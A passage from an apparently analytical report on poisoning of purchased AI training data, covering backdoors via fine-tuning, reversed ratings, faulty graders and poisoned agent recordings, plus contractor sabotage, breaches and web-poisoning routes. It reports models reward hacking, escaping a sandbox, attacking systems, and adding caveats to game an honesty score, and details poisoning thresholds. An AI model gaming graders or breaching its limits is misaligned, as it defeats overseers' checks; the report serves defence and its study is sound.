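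Fine-tuned models also gave fewer excellent answers, even with little bad data. The original GPT-4o gave 92 excellent health answers out of 100, while the model trained with 10% obvious errors gave 42 and the one trained with 25% errors gave 44. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this drop to incorrect data, but they didn't compare these results with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Since the model with more errors did slightly better, the style of the correct answers may explain the drop better than the errors do.

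The sharp change around 50% may be partly due to how the model was tested. Ouyang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token. If a model gave wrong answers with a probability equal to their share in training, this setting would mostly hide them until that share passed 50%. Chatbots usually choose among several probable tokens, so users could see wrong answers at a lower share. Finding no dangerous answers in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would be serious for a medical assistant.

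Wang and colleagues' 25% threshold for health is lower than anything in Ouyang and colleagues' results on broad harm. The two teams used different questions, graders and training data, so it is hard to say which results are closer to what a buyer would see. Neither team varied dataset size.

Judging by these tests, mistakes scattered through 10% of a large delivery probably won't make a model dangerous. The tests are much less reassuring if all the mistakes concern one drug. Six hundred wrong answers among 6,000 could be everything the model sees about that drug during fine-tuning, as with the slanted answers about Biden. A reviewer should group errors by subject before calculating an error rate, because an average of 2% across a delivery could include a small topic on which most answers are wrong.

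### Lost refusals and the effect of model size

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals, though harmful data did more damage. Wang and colleagues describe another test by Qi's team, in which the model trained on very few demonstrations of an assistant that accepts every instruction. The demonstrations were otherwise harmless, but the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

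A set like that contains no refusals to offset the damage. Someone who fine-tunes a finished assistant only on a small purchased dataset is probably at greater risk than a developer who mixes in tens of thousands of safety examples, as the Olmo 3 team did. Wang and colleagues also cite 2024 work by He and colleagues, who weakened a model's safety with a small number of examples chosen for that purpose from a much larger harmless dataset. A supplier could therefore cause damage just by selecting examples, without writing or altering any.

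Larger models may learn harmful behaviour from fewer examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They considered malicious fine-tuning, careless data selection and deliberate contamination. Larger models learned the harmful behaviour more quickly, even when little of the data was harmful.

Other experiments don't show the same pattern. Sun and colleagues found almost no relationship between model size and success once they allowed for the other factors, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a 13-billion-parameter model was about as easy to slant as the 7-billion one, and less likely to add the irrelevant line of code. These teams measured different behaviours, so size may matter for only some of them. If a buyer tests a delivery on a small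 model and finds no problem, that is weak evidence that a much larger model would be unaffected.

The table gives the amounts of bad data that had a clear effect in these experiments. Like the counts for triggers, they are not safety limits, and some teams did not test smaller amounts. The numbers for slant are low partly because the clean data contained few or no examples of the same topic or task.

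| Behaviour | Bad examples or share | Model | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand mentions in answers of any kind | 520 to 5,200 of 52,000 (1% to 10%) | OPT, up to 6.7 billion parameters | 2023 | Shu and colleagues |
| Negative slant on one politician | 26 of 52,000 (0.05%) for a 26% rate | Alpaca 7B | 2023 | Yan and colleagues |
| Irrelevant line in Python programs | About 260 of 52,000 (0.5%) | Alpaca 7B | 2023 | Yan and colleagues |
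| Planted words in poems | 10 added to 1,000 (1%) for an average rate of 38.8% | 12 open models | 2026 | Sun and colleagues |
| Broad misalignment from subtly wrong health advice | 1,500 of 6,000 (25%) | GPT-4o | 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
| Broad misalignment from insecure code | 4,500 of 6,000 (75%) | GPT-4o | 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
| Dangerous answers on finance, health or law | 3,000 of 6,000 (50%) for rates of 6% to 10% | GPT-4o | 2025 | Ouyang and colleagues |
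| Weaker refusals | Very few demonstrations of total obedience, or ordinary harmless data for a smaller effect | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 | 2023 | Qi and colleagues |

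## Ratings, graders and recorded agent work

In the experiments so far, the model learned bad behaviour by imitating bad answers. Much of the data developers buy works differently. A rating adds no text for the model to copy, and a practice task may contain no answer. A recorded agent session gives the model actions to imitate, but most of them make sense only in light of what the agent has just read. These differences affect how many bad items it takes to do harm and how easily a reviewer can find them.

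### Ratings that train a scoring model

A developer who trains a separate scoring model, called a reward model, uses ratings in two steps. In the first, if the rater's chosen answer scores *c* and the rejected one scores *d*, training minimises

log(1 + *e*^(*d* − *c*))

which pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. The assistant then writes its own answers to a set of requests, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The rater's choices reach the assistant only through these scores.

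Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested how many wrong ratings it takes for their effect to survive both steps. They started with about 42,500 conversations in which crowd workers had picked the less harmful of two answers. In some conversations, they added a trigger to the request and reversed the choice. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

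Reversing a small share of the ratings was enough to corrupt the reward model. Without poisoned data, the smaller reward model agreed with the human choice in 73% of test pairs that contained the trigger. After the team reversed 212 ratings (0.5%), agreement fell to 42.5%, so the model scored the harmful answer higher in most of these pairs. With 5% reversed, agreement fell to 28%. On requests without the trigger, it stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the problem.

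The assistant itself was much harder to change. It gave harmful answers to requests containing the trigger only when the team reversed about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100. Reversing 3% was enough if reinforcement learning ran for two passes, although the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if all the reversed ratings concerned one subject, such as murder, but then the effect hardly spread to other subjects.

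The reward-model step raises the required share because the attacker no longer writes the answers. In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can write the exact answer the model learns to reproduce. A dishonest rater controls only the request and the choice, so the assistant has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reward it. According to Rando and Tramèr, reversing more ratings both makes the reward model more confident in its wrong judgement and puts the trigger into more of the requests used for reinforcement learning. The second effect occurs only if the developer uses the same requests in both steps. With fresh requests, the trigger would probably never appear, and the assistant would have little chance to learn the behaviour.

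Rando and Tramèr call a 5% share likely impractical for an attacker, but one person producing a rating a minute could finish 2,100 in 35 hours. In a set the size of Olmo 3's 200,000 preference pairs, 5% would be 10,000 ratings, which is a lot more work. The experiment doesn't show whether an attack on a larger set would need 2,100 reversed ratings or 5% of the set, because the team never varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of reversed ratings fixed.

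### Ratings that adjust the model directly

Direct preference optimisation uses no reward model. It measures how much more likely the model has become to write each answer since this training began, and it widens the gap between the chosen answer and the rejected one. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, they altered 3% of 160,800 pairs (about 4,800) so that when a request contained the trigger, the preferred answer mentioned a target such as Tesla, Donald Trump or immigration.

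The effect varied widely between models and targets. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. In Llama-3-8B, the increase was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. This is another reason not to rely on a trial with a different model.

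Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered pairs from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the share of answers that mentioned the company roughly followed

*f* = *e*^(143.37*r* − 7.41)

where *r* is the share of altered pairs. This gives 0.25% at *r* = 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The team concludes that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. Its own formula points the other way for small shares, since almost all of the increase comes above 3%.

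Another of the team's tests more closely resembles what a biased rater might do. The team swapped which answer was marked as preferred in 5% of 61,966 pairs, choosing pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed in one quality, such as helpfulness. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, on a scale where most of the unaltered models scored between 40 and 65. Honesty scores fell by at most 12 points. A reviewer checking one of these pairs would often have found two comparable answers and a defensible choice.

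The planted behaviour also spread to cues not in the training data. In one version, the altered pairs included the year 2024 or 2025, and the others included 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 for 2023 and 27 for 2024. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which had not appeared in training.

Fu and colleagues then planted the same mentions through supervised fine-tuning, so the two kinds of data can be compared directly. The table shows the average increase in mentions, in percentage points.

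| Model | Altered answers to imitate | Altered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 96.7 | 81.9 |

The likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the altered answer, including the brand name. Direct preference optimisation only has to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, which it can do by making the rejected answer less likely. A model can therefore learn to rank the planted answer higher without often writing anything like it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar result in a newer experiment that altered 10% of the pairs. The models learned the planted preference, but it carried over only partly to their answers to new requests.

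Ratings also had less effect than answers in an experiment with good data. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, fine-tuned a model on about 2,800 answers prepared by scholars of Islamic ethics and related fields. In blind comparisons with a baseline model, expert assessors preferred the fine-tuned model in 51% of judgements and the baseline in 14%. Adding 5,400 preference pairs gave a smaller advantage, 28% to 21%, which could be due to chance. However, the pairs had less room to improve the model because they came second and reused the expert answers.

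### One faulty grader, many attempts

A model may attempt a task dozens of times, and a flaw in the grader affects every attempt. The model may then learn to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives the example of a coding task whose grader checks only whether the tests pass. The model learns to write the expected outputs into the program instead of fixing the bug. Similarly, a customer-service agent that scores points for closing tickets learns to close them without solving the customers' problems.

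The usual scoring method makes such a shortcut spread quickly, whereas a wrong sample answer has no comparable way of reinforcing itself. Suppose the model attempts a task 16 times, 15 honest attempts fail, and one attempt finds a shortcut and scores 1. The software subtracts the group's average, so the shortcut gets +0.94 and each honest attempt gets −0.06. The next time the model trains on the task, perhaps eight attempts use the shortcut. Those get +0.5 each and the honest ones get −0.5, so training now pushes strongly against honest work. Training on the task stops reinforcing the shortcut only when every attempt uses it.

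Difficulty checks can miss broken tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. An impossible task would pass that check if the model occasionally got credit for using a shortcut. Someone has to read the successful attempts to tell a hard task from a broken one.

Reward hacking may also change behaviour outside the practice tasks. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. The team had first told the models about the shortcuts, either in the prompt or through extra training documents. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

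When the prompt described the shortcuts and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. The broader misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one of the worst cases, a small Olmo model that had learned about the shortcuts from documents misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average over six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. On three of the others, the rate was between 2.5% and 5.5%. A comparison model, trained the same way but with the shortcuts disabled, also became slightly more likely to misbehave, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

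*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group's models learned to cheat less readily than expected, possibly because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the group taught them through supervised fine-tuning.

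The strongest evidence that the habit can spread comes from a much larger model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real environments, all known to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted system and attacked the infrastructure of outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to that degree in the cybersecurity simulations. In tests without a clear grader, the trained model appeared well behaved, so a buyer who tested it only with ordinary conversations could have missed the change.

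All 80 environments were faulty, so the result does not show what one bad environment would do among a hundred good ones. Anthropic still calls defective training environments "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior", but says they are not the only cause.

### Defects in purchased environments

More than 35 companies sell reinforcement learning environments, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which often cost about $20,000 each. No buyer seems to have published a defect rate for purchased environments. The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of them in that time for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong configuration. Anthropic does not say how many of the flagged environments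 it had bought.

Defects also got past review at Anthropic because its teams were producing environments faster than they could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. In February, the company had discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer and adding excessive caveats to raise its honesty score.

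Some faults punish good work instead of rewarding cheating. In one of Auriel W's examples, a copy of a sales system returns old data when it is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on that data but gets a low score, and over many attempts it learns to avoid the correct procedure. Other environments carry data over between attempts, so the model gets credit or blame for something it didn't do. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that a team should fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes more than 5% of episodes to fail. These observations come from one practitioner, who doesn't count how often the faults occur, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees also complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

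Suppliers sell some environments to more than one customer, so a defect can affect several developers at once. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence. A buyer that chooses the cheaper licence might benefit from other customers' fault reports, if the supplier passes the corrections on.

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, all in environments built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error by the partner had left it open. Anthropic also blames the models' own recklessness and biased reasoning. These were evaluations, but a similar mistake in a training environment could reward a model for such an attack.

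### Recorded agent sessions

A recorded session lists what an agent saw and what it did at each step. Fine-tuning teaches the model to take the same action in the same situation, so each step is a training example and one session can contain dozens. A bad step may be hard to notice because the rest of the session is useful work.

*Malice in Agentland* tested recordings from τ-Bench, a benchmark where an agent uses tools to serve customers, and WebArena, where it works on simulated websites. The planted backdoor made the agent send a user's private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared. The paper studied three ways an attacker could get the backdoor into a model: supplying altered recordings, publishing a base model that already contained it, or controlling a website or tool that misleads the agent making the recordings. The table covers the first and third routes.

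| Route | Benchmark | Bad items in training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | τ-Bench | 40 (1%) | 0% |
| Altered recordings | τ-Bench | 80 (2%) | 1% |
| Altered recordings | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97% |
| Altered recordings | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99% |
| Misled recording agent | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Misled recording agent | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 92% |

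The WebArena items are single steps rather than whole sessions, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. On τ-Bench, adding 20 more bad recordings raised the backdoor's success rate from 1% to 97%. A buyer who trains a trial model on half of a delivery could therefore find no backdoor, even though training on the full delivery would create a working one.

The third route works even if everyone at the supplier is honest. An agent making recordings follows an instruction hidden in a page it visits or a tool it uses, and the session goes into the dataset. Before fine-tuning, the same hidden instructions worked on the student models 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Fine-tuning on the recordings raised those rates to 100% and 92%.

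Normal task scores didn't reveal the data leaks, because the recordings also taught the agents to do their jobs. Training on recordings from the misled agent raised the share of completed tasks from 23% to 44% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16% on WebArena. Models trained on directly altered recordings did about as well as those trained on clean ones. Leaking the data took an extra action but didn't stop the agent from finishing its task. When the researchers instead planted a behaviour that sent the agent to another website, it completed only 5% of its tasks.

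Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor, for a similar reason. The grader checked only whether the agent had finished the task, and the trigger never appeared in the 200 clean tasks used for training. Three passes over those tasks raised the completion rate from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%.

Automatic screening of the recordings did little better. Four safety models each caught less than 8% of the directly altered items, and one of them also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench data. The best result was on the misled agent's web recordings, where screening caught 69% with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 bad items, and 225 were enough to have some effect.

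The average coding-agent recording in the Rufus-Air mixture has about 9,700 counted tokens, which would take perhaps half an hour to read. That count excludes tool results, where a hidden instruction from a compromised tool would appear. A reviewer who reads only the agent's actions to save time might see a leak but not what caused it.

### Comparison with instruction data

The experiments used different models and planted different behaviours, so the counts below give only a rough order.

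| Purchased material | Bad items that had a clear effect | What a reviewer has to judge | How far the effect spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 50 to 100 for a simple trigger | One request and its answer | To new requests, and sometimes to unrelated subjects |
| Ratings | About 2,100 through a reward model, or 4,800 pairs with very uneven results | A choice between two plausible answers | To other harmful subjects, or to similar triggers |
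| Graders | Unknown, with 80 faulty environments used together | Scoring rules and the attempts they reward | From practice tasks to simulated attacks, but inconsistently in open models |
| Recorded agent sessions | 100 sessions, or 454 single steps | A long series of actions and tool results | To new tasks on the same benchmark |

It takes more bad items to change a model through ratings than through the other kinds of data, and ratings are probably also the hardest to judge one at a time. Even the reward model trained on clean data disagreed with the human choice in about a quarter of test pairs, so if a reviewer disagrees with a similar share of a rater's choices, that is little evidence of dishonesty. A pattern across hundreds of choices would be better evidence, but the buyer can look for one only if the supplier records who made each choice.

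Rando and Tramèr argue that a backdoor planted through ratings carries over to new subjects better than one planted through supervised fine-tuning. In their tests, supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data did not produce harmful answers across new subjects, but reinforcement learning did. This probably isn't a general rule, since Souly and colleagues' 100 poisoned instruction examples made Llama comply with almost every harmful request that contained the trigger.

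Faulty graders have the widest reported effects, but nobody has measured how many faulty graders it takes to cause them. Their mistakes can also affect training after the graders are fixed, because developers reuse successful attempts as training text. A run in which a model cheated to get a high score can become an example for another model to imitate. A buyer who corrects a grader should also find and remove the runs it wrongly approved.

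## Who is in a position to alter the data

To plant a backdoor or a slant, someone has to put bad items into the training set and get them past whoever checks it. Many people handle a purchased item before training, and what each of them can change depends on when they handle it.

### One item from order to delivery

Suppose a developer orders 10,000 medical answers from a supplier. The developer's staff specify the subjects, the format and the standard for acceptance, and a manager at the supplier turns the order into instructions for contractors. Someone who changed those instructions could alter thousands of answers at once without any contractor breaking the rules. Suppliers don't always protect such files well. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that in 2025 Scale AI had at least seven of Google's confidential instruction manuals in public Google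 Docs, and that anyone with the link could edit some of the company's documents.

The supplier may find its contractors through another company. A LinkedIn post from a firm called Crossing Hurdles led the former content marketer in 凤凰网's feature to an interview with Mercor's AI. The job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

A contractor then writes the question and the answer, and often the grading criteria too. Other contractors review them. On some Mercor projects, one team plays the staff of an invented company and produces a hundred or more files, such as meeting minutes and financial forecasts. A second team uses these files to build tasks that a model can't yet do. If someone on the first team put a false figure into a forecast, the second team would have nothing to check it against.

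After review, the supplier usually stores, filters and exports the items. But according to Mercor (2026), many developers have contractors work on the developer's own platform, so the developer holds each answer from the moment the contractor types it. Either way, the developer's staff and models prepare the data for training. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a rogue person or AI model inside a developer could poison practice environments or alignment data.

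| Point in the chain | Who could change the data | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The developer's staff | Colleagues who approve the order |
| Instructions | The supplier's managers, or anyone who can edit the file | The developer, if it compares the instructions with the order |
| Writing | The contractor, or whoever is using the contractor's account | A reviewer, if the fault shows in a single item |
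| Review | Reviewers who edit items or approve bad ones | A second reviewer, if there is one |
| Storage and export | The supplier's staff, or anyone with their passwords | Probably nobody, unless someone kept an earlier copy |
| Preparation for training | The developer's data team and its models | Colleagues who compare the training file with the delivery |

### Careless and dishonest work

Contractors are the source of most of the documented problems. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that suppliers had dismissed several people on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. The projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that doing so is the surest way to lose the job.

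An internal document for reviewers on these projects bans AI-detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and they may not tell contractors what made them suspicious. They look for signs of someone saving effort, including repetitive wording, too many dashes and very fast work. A saboteur who patiently wrote each item by hand would show none of these signs.

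Time pressure explains some of the cheating. A retail specialist at Mercor saw the time allowed for each task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, according to 凤凰网. She switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to make her question harder. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result looked machine-written and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

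Lack of training probably causes honest mistakes as well. In a survey of 160 US data workers for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. The union campaigns for these workers and has an interest in showing bad conditions, but a buyer also has reason to worry about them.

The worst reported case is Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents. Contractors on a programme meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody checked whether they had the required degrees, and that another department once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team. Some people who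 lost their accounts came back by hiding their location.

Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before sending anything to customers. The reporting doesn't establish how much bad work reached Google. Even if a lot did, spammers who only want to be paid have no common aim, so their errors are unlikely to teach a model one consistent behaviour.

### Rented accounts

A supplier may not know who wrote an item. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so people elsewhere rent or buy accounts in the names of residents of those countries.

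One reporter posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the reporter's personal details and began to open an account, using a service that made the man's internet connection appear to come from a Spanish home. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of the reporter's identity card. The second reporter advertised for someone to work on his account for 40% of the pay. One applicant said he already worked on a Canadian account and that its owner gave him 50%. Another, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

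These claims may be unreliable because they come from sellers, some of whom are swindlers. The reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that this sometimes works.

The people in the market for rented accounts seem to want better pay, and AlgorithmWatch found no sign that any of them wanted to damage a model. But a rented account gets around a background check, because the supplier checks the owner and someone else does the work. It also makes the record of who wrote what unreliable, since ten items from ten accounts could all come from one person.

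### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers stole data from Mercor. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and the code collected passwords and access keys from companies that installed it. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

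The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), court filings and the hackers' claims describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Customers also worried that the files might reveal how they select and label training data. Mercor later said that the effect on customers was "very limited" and that the breach affected sensitive information for only a small part of its nearly five million experts. Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April, according to Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (2026).

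Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Meta later ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This seems to conflict with Mercor's June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it.

All of these accounts describe theft, and none reports that the intruder altered training data. Mercor's two statements neither mention that possibility nor rule it out. Stolen credentials often let an intruder change files as well as read them. A customer with copies from before 24 March could compare them with later versions.

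Theft could also make later poisoning easier. Someone with a supplier's instructions would know what reviewers look for, and someone with contractors' identity documents might be able to open accounts in their names.

### Evidence of deliberate poisoning

The clearest first-hand account of sabotage comes from another contractor who spoke to Cox and had worked for various AI companies. This person sometimes picked the worst answers to damage the models' training, and at other times chose at random. Choosing at random was careless, but the deliberate choices fit the definition of data poisoning. The contractor is anonymous, however, and nobody has measured any effect.

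The contractor doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. A rough calculation supports this. If 300 people each supply the same number of ratings and one always picks the worse answer, 0.3% of the ratings are reversed. Rando and Tramèr had to reverse about 5% for the backdoor to reach the assistant, and all their reversed ratings had the same trigger.

None of the reporting on Mercor, Scale AI, Outlier or OpenAI's contractors describes a confirmed case of someone using a supplier's data to plant a behaviour in a commercial model. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning through the web. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor and a developer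 that found one might not disclose it.

### How long one contractor would need

The simplest triggers took about 50 to 100 examples. The table gives a rough estimate of how long one person would need to write that many, based on reported working conditions. The hours per task come from the retail specialist's time limits. The hours per day come from the union's survey, which found a median of 29 paid hours a week, or 5.8 hours a day over five days. These two figures come from different groups of workers, and the half-hour item in the last row is an assumption.

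| Type of item | Hours per item | Days for 50 | Days for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert task, original time limit | 8 | 69 | 138 |
| Expert task, after the first cut | 5 | 43 | 86 |
| Expert task, after the second cut | 3.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Short request and answer | 0.5 | 4 | 9 |

So one contractor could write enough short items in a week or two, while expert tasks would take one to seven months. This assumes that every item the contractor writes is bad. If only one in ten were bad, to make them harder to spot, producing 50 bad expert tasks at the shortest time limit would take about 300 working days. Few projects seem to last that long. The former content marketer's first project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later.

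A supplier can make sabotage harder by limiting how much each person contributes. A limit on weekly hours only slows a saboteur down. The numbers in the following examples are invented. A total limit of 25 items per person in each dataset is much stronger, because 50 bad items would then take two people and 100 would take four. The limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, because someone with 40 rented accounts could otherwise submit 1,000 items.

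Random assignment helps when the planted behaviour needs a particular kind of request. If an attacker wants to affect refunds and 5% of the requests in the pool concern them, they would have to complete about 1,000 tasks to receive 50 suitable ones. At half an hour each, that takes 86 working days, compared with four for 50 tasks. Random assignment helps much less when contractors write their own questions, because a dishonest contractor could put the trigger into every item.

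A second review matters most if a single suspicious item leads the supplier to examine everything else from the same person. If a reviewer has a probability *d* of recognising a bad item, and *k* reviewers independently check each of *n* bad items, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − *d*)^(*nk*)

If a dataset contains 50 bad items and a review has a 5% chance of recognising each, one review has a 92% chance of recognising at least one, and two reviews have a more than 99% chance. If the chance of recognising each item is only 1%, those figures fall to 39% for one review and 63% for two.

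The formula probably overstates how much the second review helps, because two reviewers with the same instructions tend to miss the same things. If neither has any reason to find an order code suspicious, *d* is close to zero for both, and a third or fourth reviewer wouldn't help much. As with ratings, a well-disguised trigger may show only when someone compares many items from the same contractor.

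Collecting several ratings of each pair of answers only partly protects a dataset from a saboteur. Suppose three people vote, honest raters pick the better answer 75% of the time, and a saboteur always picks the worse one. The two honest raters disagree in 37.5% of cases, which lets the saboteur decide, and both are wrong in another 6.25%. The worse answer therefore wins about 44% of the time, compared with about 16% if all three raters were honest.

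### Poisoning through the web

Anyone can publish a web page without an interview, an identity check or a review, but getting that page into a training set is harder. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two reliable ways to do it.

The first attack uses expired web addresses. Some image datasets are lists of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of an address stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put a different picture there. The team calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of the ten datasets studied, and at least 0.79% in the most exposed one. But the attacker could not change the captions, which limits what a model could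 learn from the altered images.

The second way is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia's volunteers remove vandalism within minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to enter a training set. But Wikipedia made its downloadable copies by going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could work out to the minute when an article would be copied and edit it just before. The copy would keep the false text even after a volunteer corrected the live page.

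Carlini and colleagues proposed fixes for both problems. A dataset's publisher can include a digital fingerprint of each file so that users notice if the content has changed. The publishers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order or wait for corrections before including recent edits. In 2023, the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls such attacks "increasingly practical".

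Web text also has to pass the developer's filters. Filters like Olmo 3's, which drop low-scoring pages and repeat the best ones, would probably remove a page of gibberish. But a fluent article with a false claim might score well enough to be repeated, which would help the attacker.

The volume of web text is a weaker defence than it seems, since more clean text did not dilute the attack in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Volume does affect how likely an attacker is to get an ordinary page collected, and how likely the developer is to find it afterwards.

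A contractor needs an account and some form of identity to get the work, but most approved items probably reach training in the format the model will use. The supplier also has the contractor's payment record and work history, so if a buyer finds one poisoned answer, the supplier can remove everything else from that account. A developer can remove the rest of a poisoned website in the same way. Neither step is enough if the attacker has other accounts or sites.

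## Deciding which purchases to examine first

A buyer who receives more datasets than its reviewers can examine at once needs to decide which to check first, and general standards give little help. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) notes that the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST mentions supply chains only in passing. The evidence so far suggests four questions to ask about each dataset, and the buyer can score each answer from 1 to 3.

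1. Could one person or one supplier insert enough bad items? Score 3 if a single contributor could, 2 if it would take a manager at the supplier or someone with a manager's passwords, and 1 if several unconnected people would have to cooperate.
2. Would the effect survive later training? Score 3 if no later stage opposes the behaviour, 2 if the experiments disagree, and 1 if a later stage trains directly against it.
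3. Would ordinary tests miss it? Score 3 if the model would look normal, 2 if careful testers might notice something, and 1 if routine tests would reveal it.
4. How serious would it be? Score 3 for danger to people or attacks on real systems, 2 for costly or misleading answers, and 1 for a nuisance.

The buyer then multiplies the four scores, because a bad item does harm only if it gets in, lasts and goes unnoticed. The result lies between 1 and 81.

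How many examples a model needs depends on the behaviour being taught. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) taught a Qwen model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and the trigger worked every time after 896 examples. Teaching the model a hidden loyalty to one politician with the same training method took about 60,000 conversations. A buyer should therefore base its scores on the simplest behaviour that would do serious harm, since a saboteur would probably choose that one.

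The answer to the last question depends on what the model is for. Sheh and Geappen point out that data from unknown authors may be an acceptable risk when a model is learning everyday language, but unsuitable for specialised terms or critical tasks, so the same file could score 1 for one customer and 3 for another.

Finally, the buyer divides the score by the hours a full check would take, which favours sets small enough to read.

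### An invented buyer with five purchases

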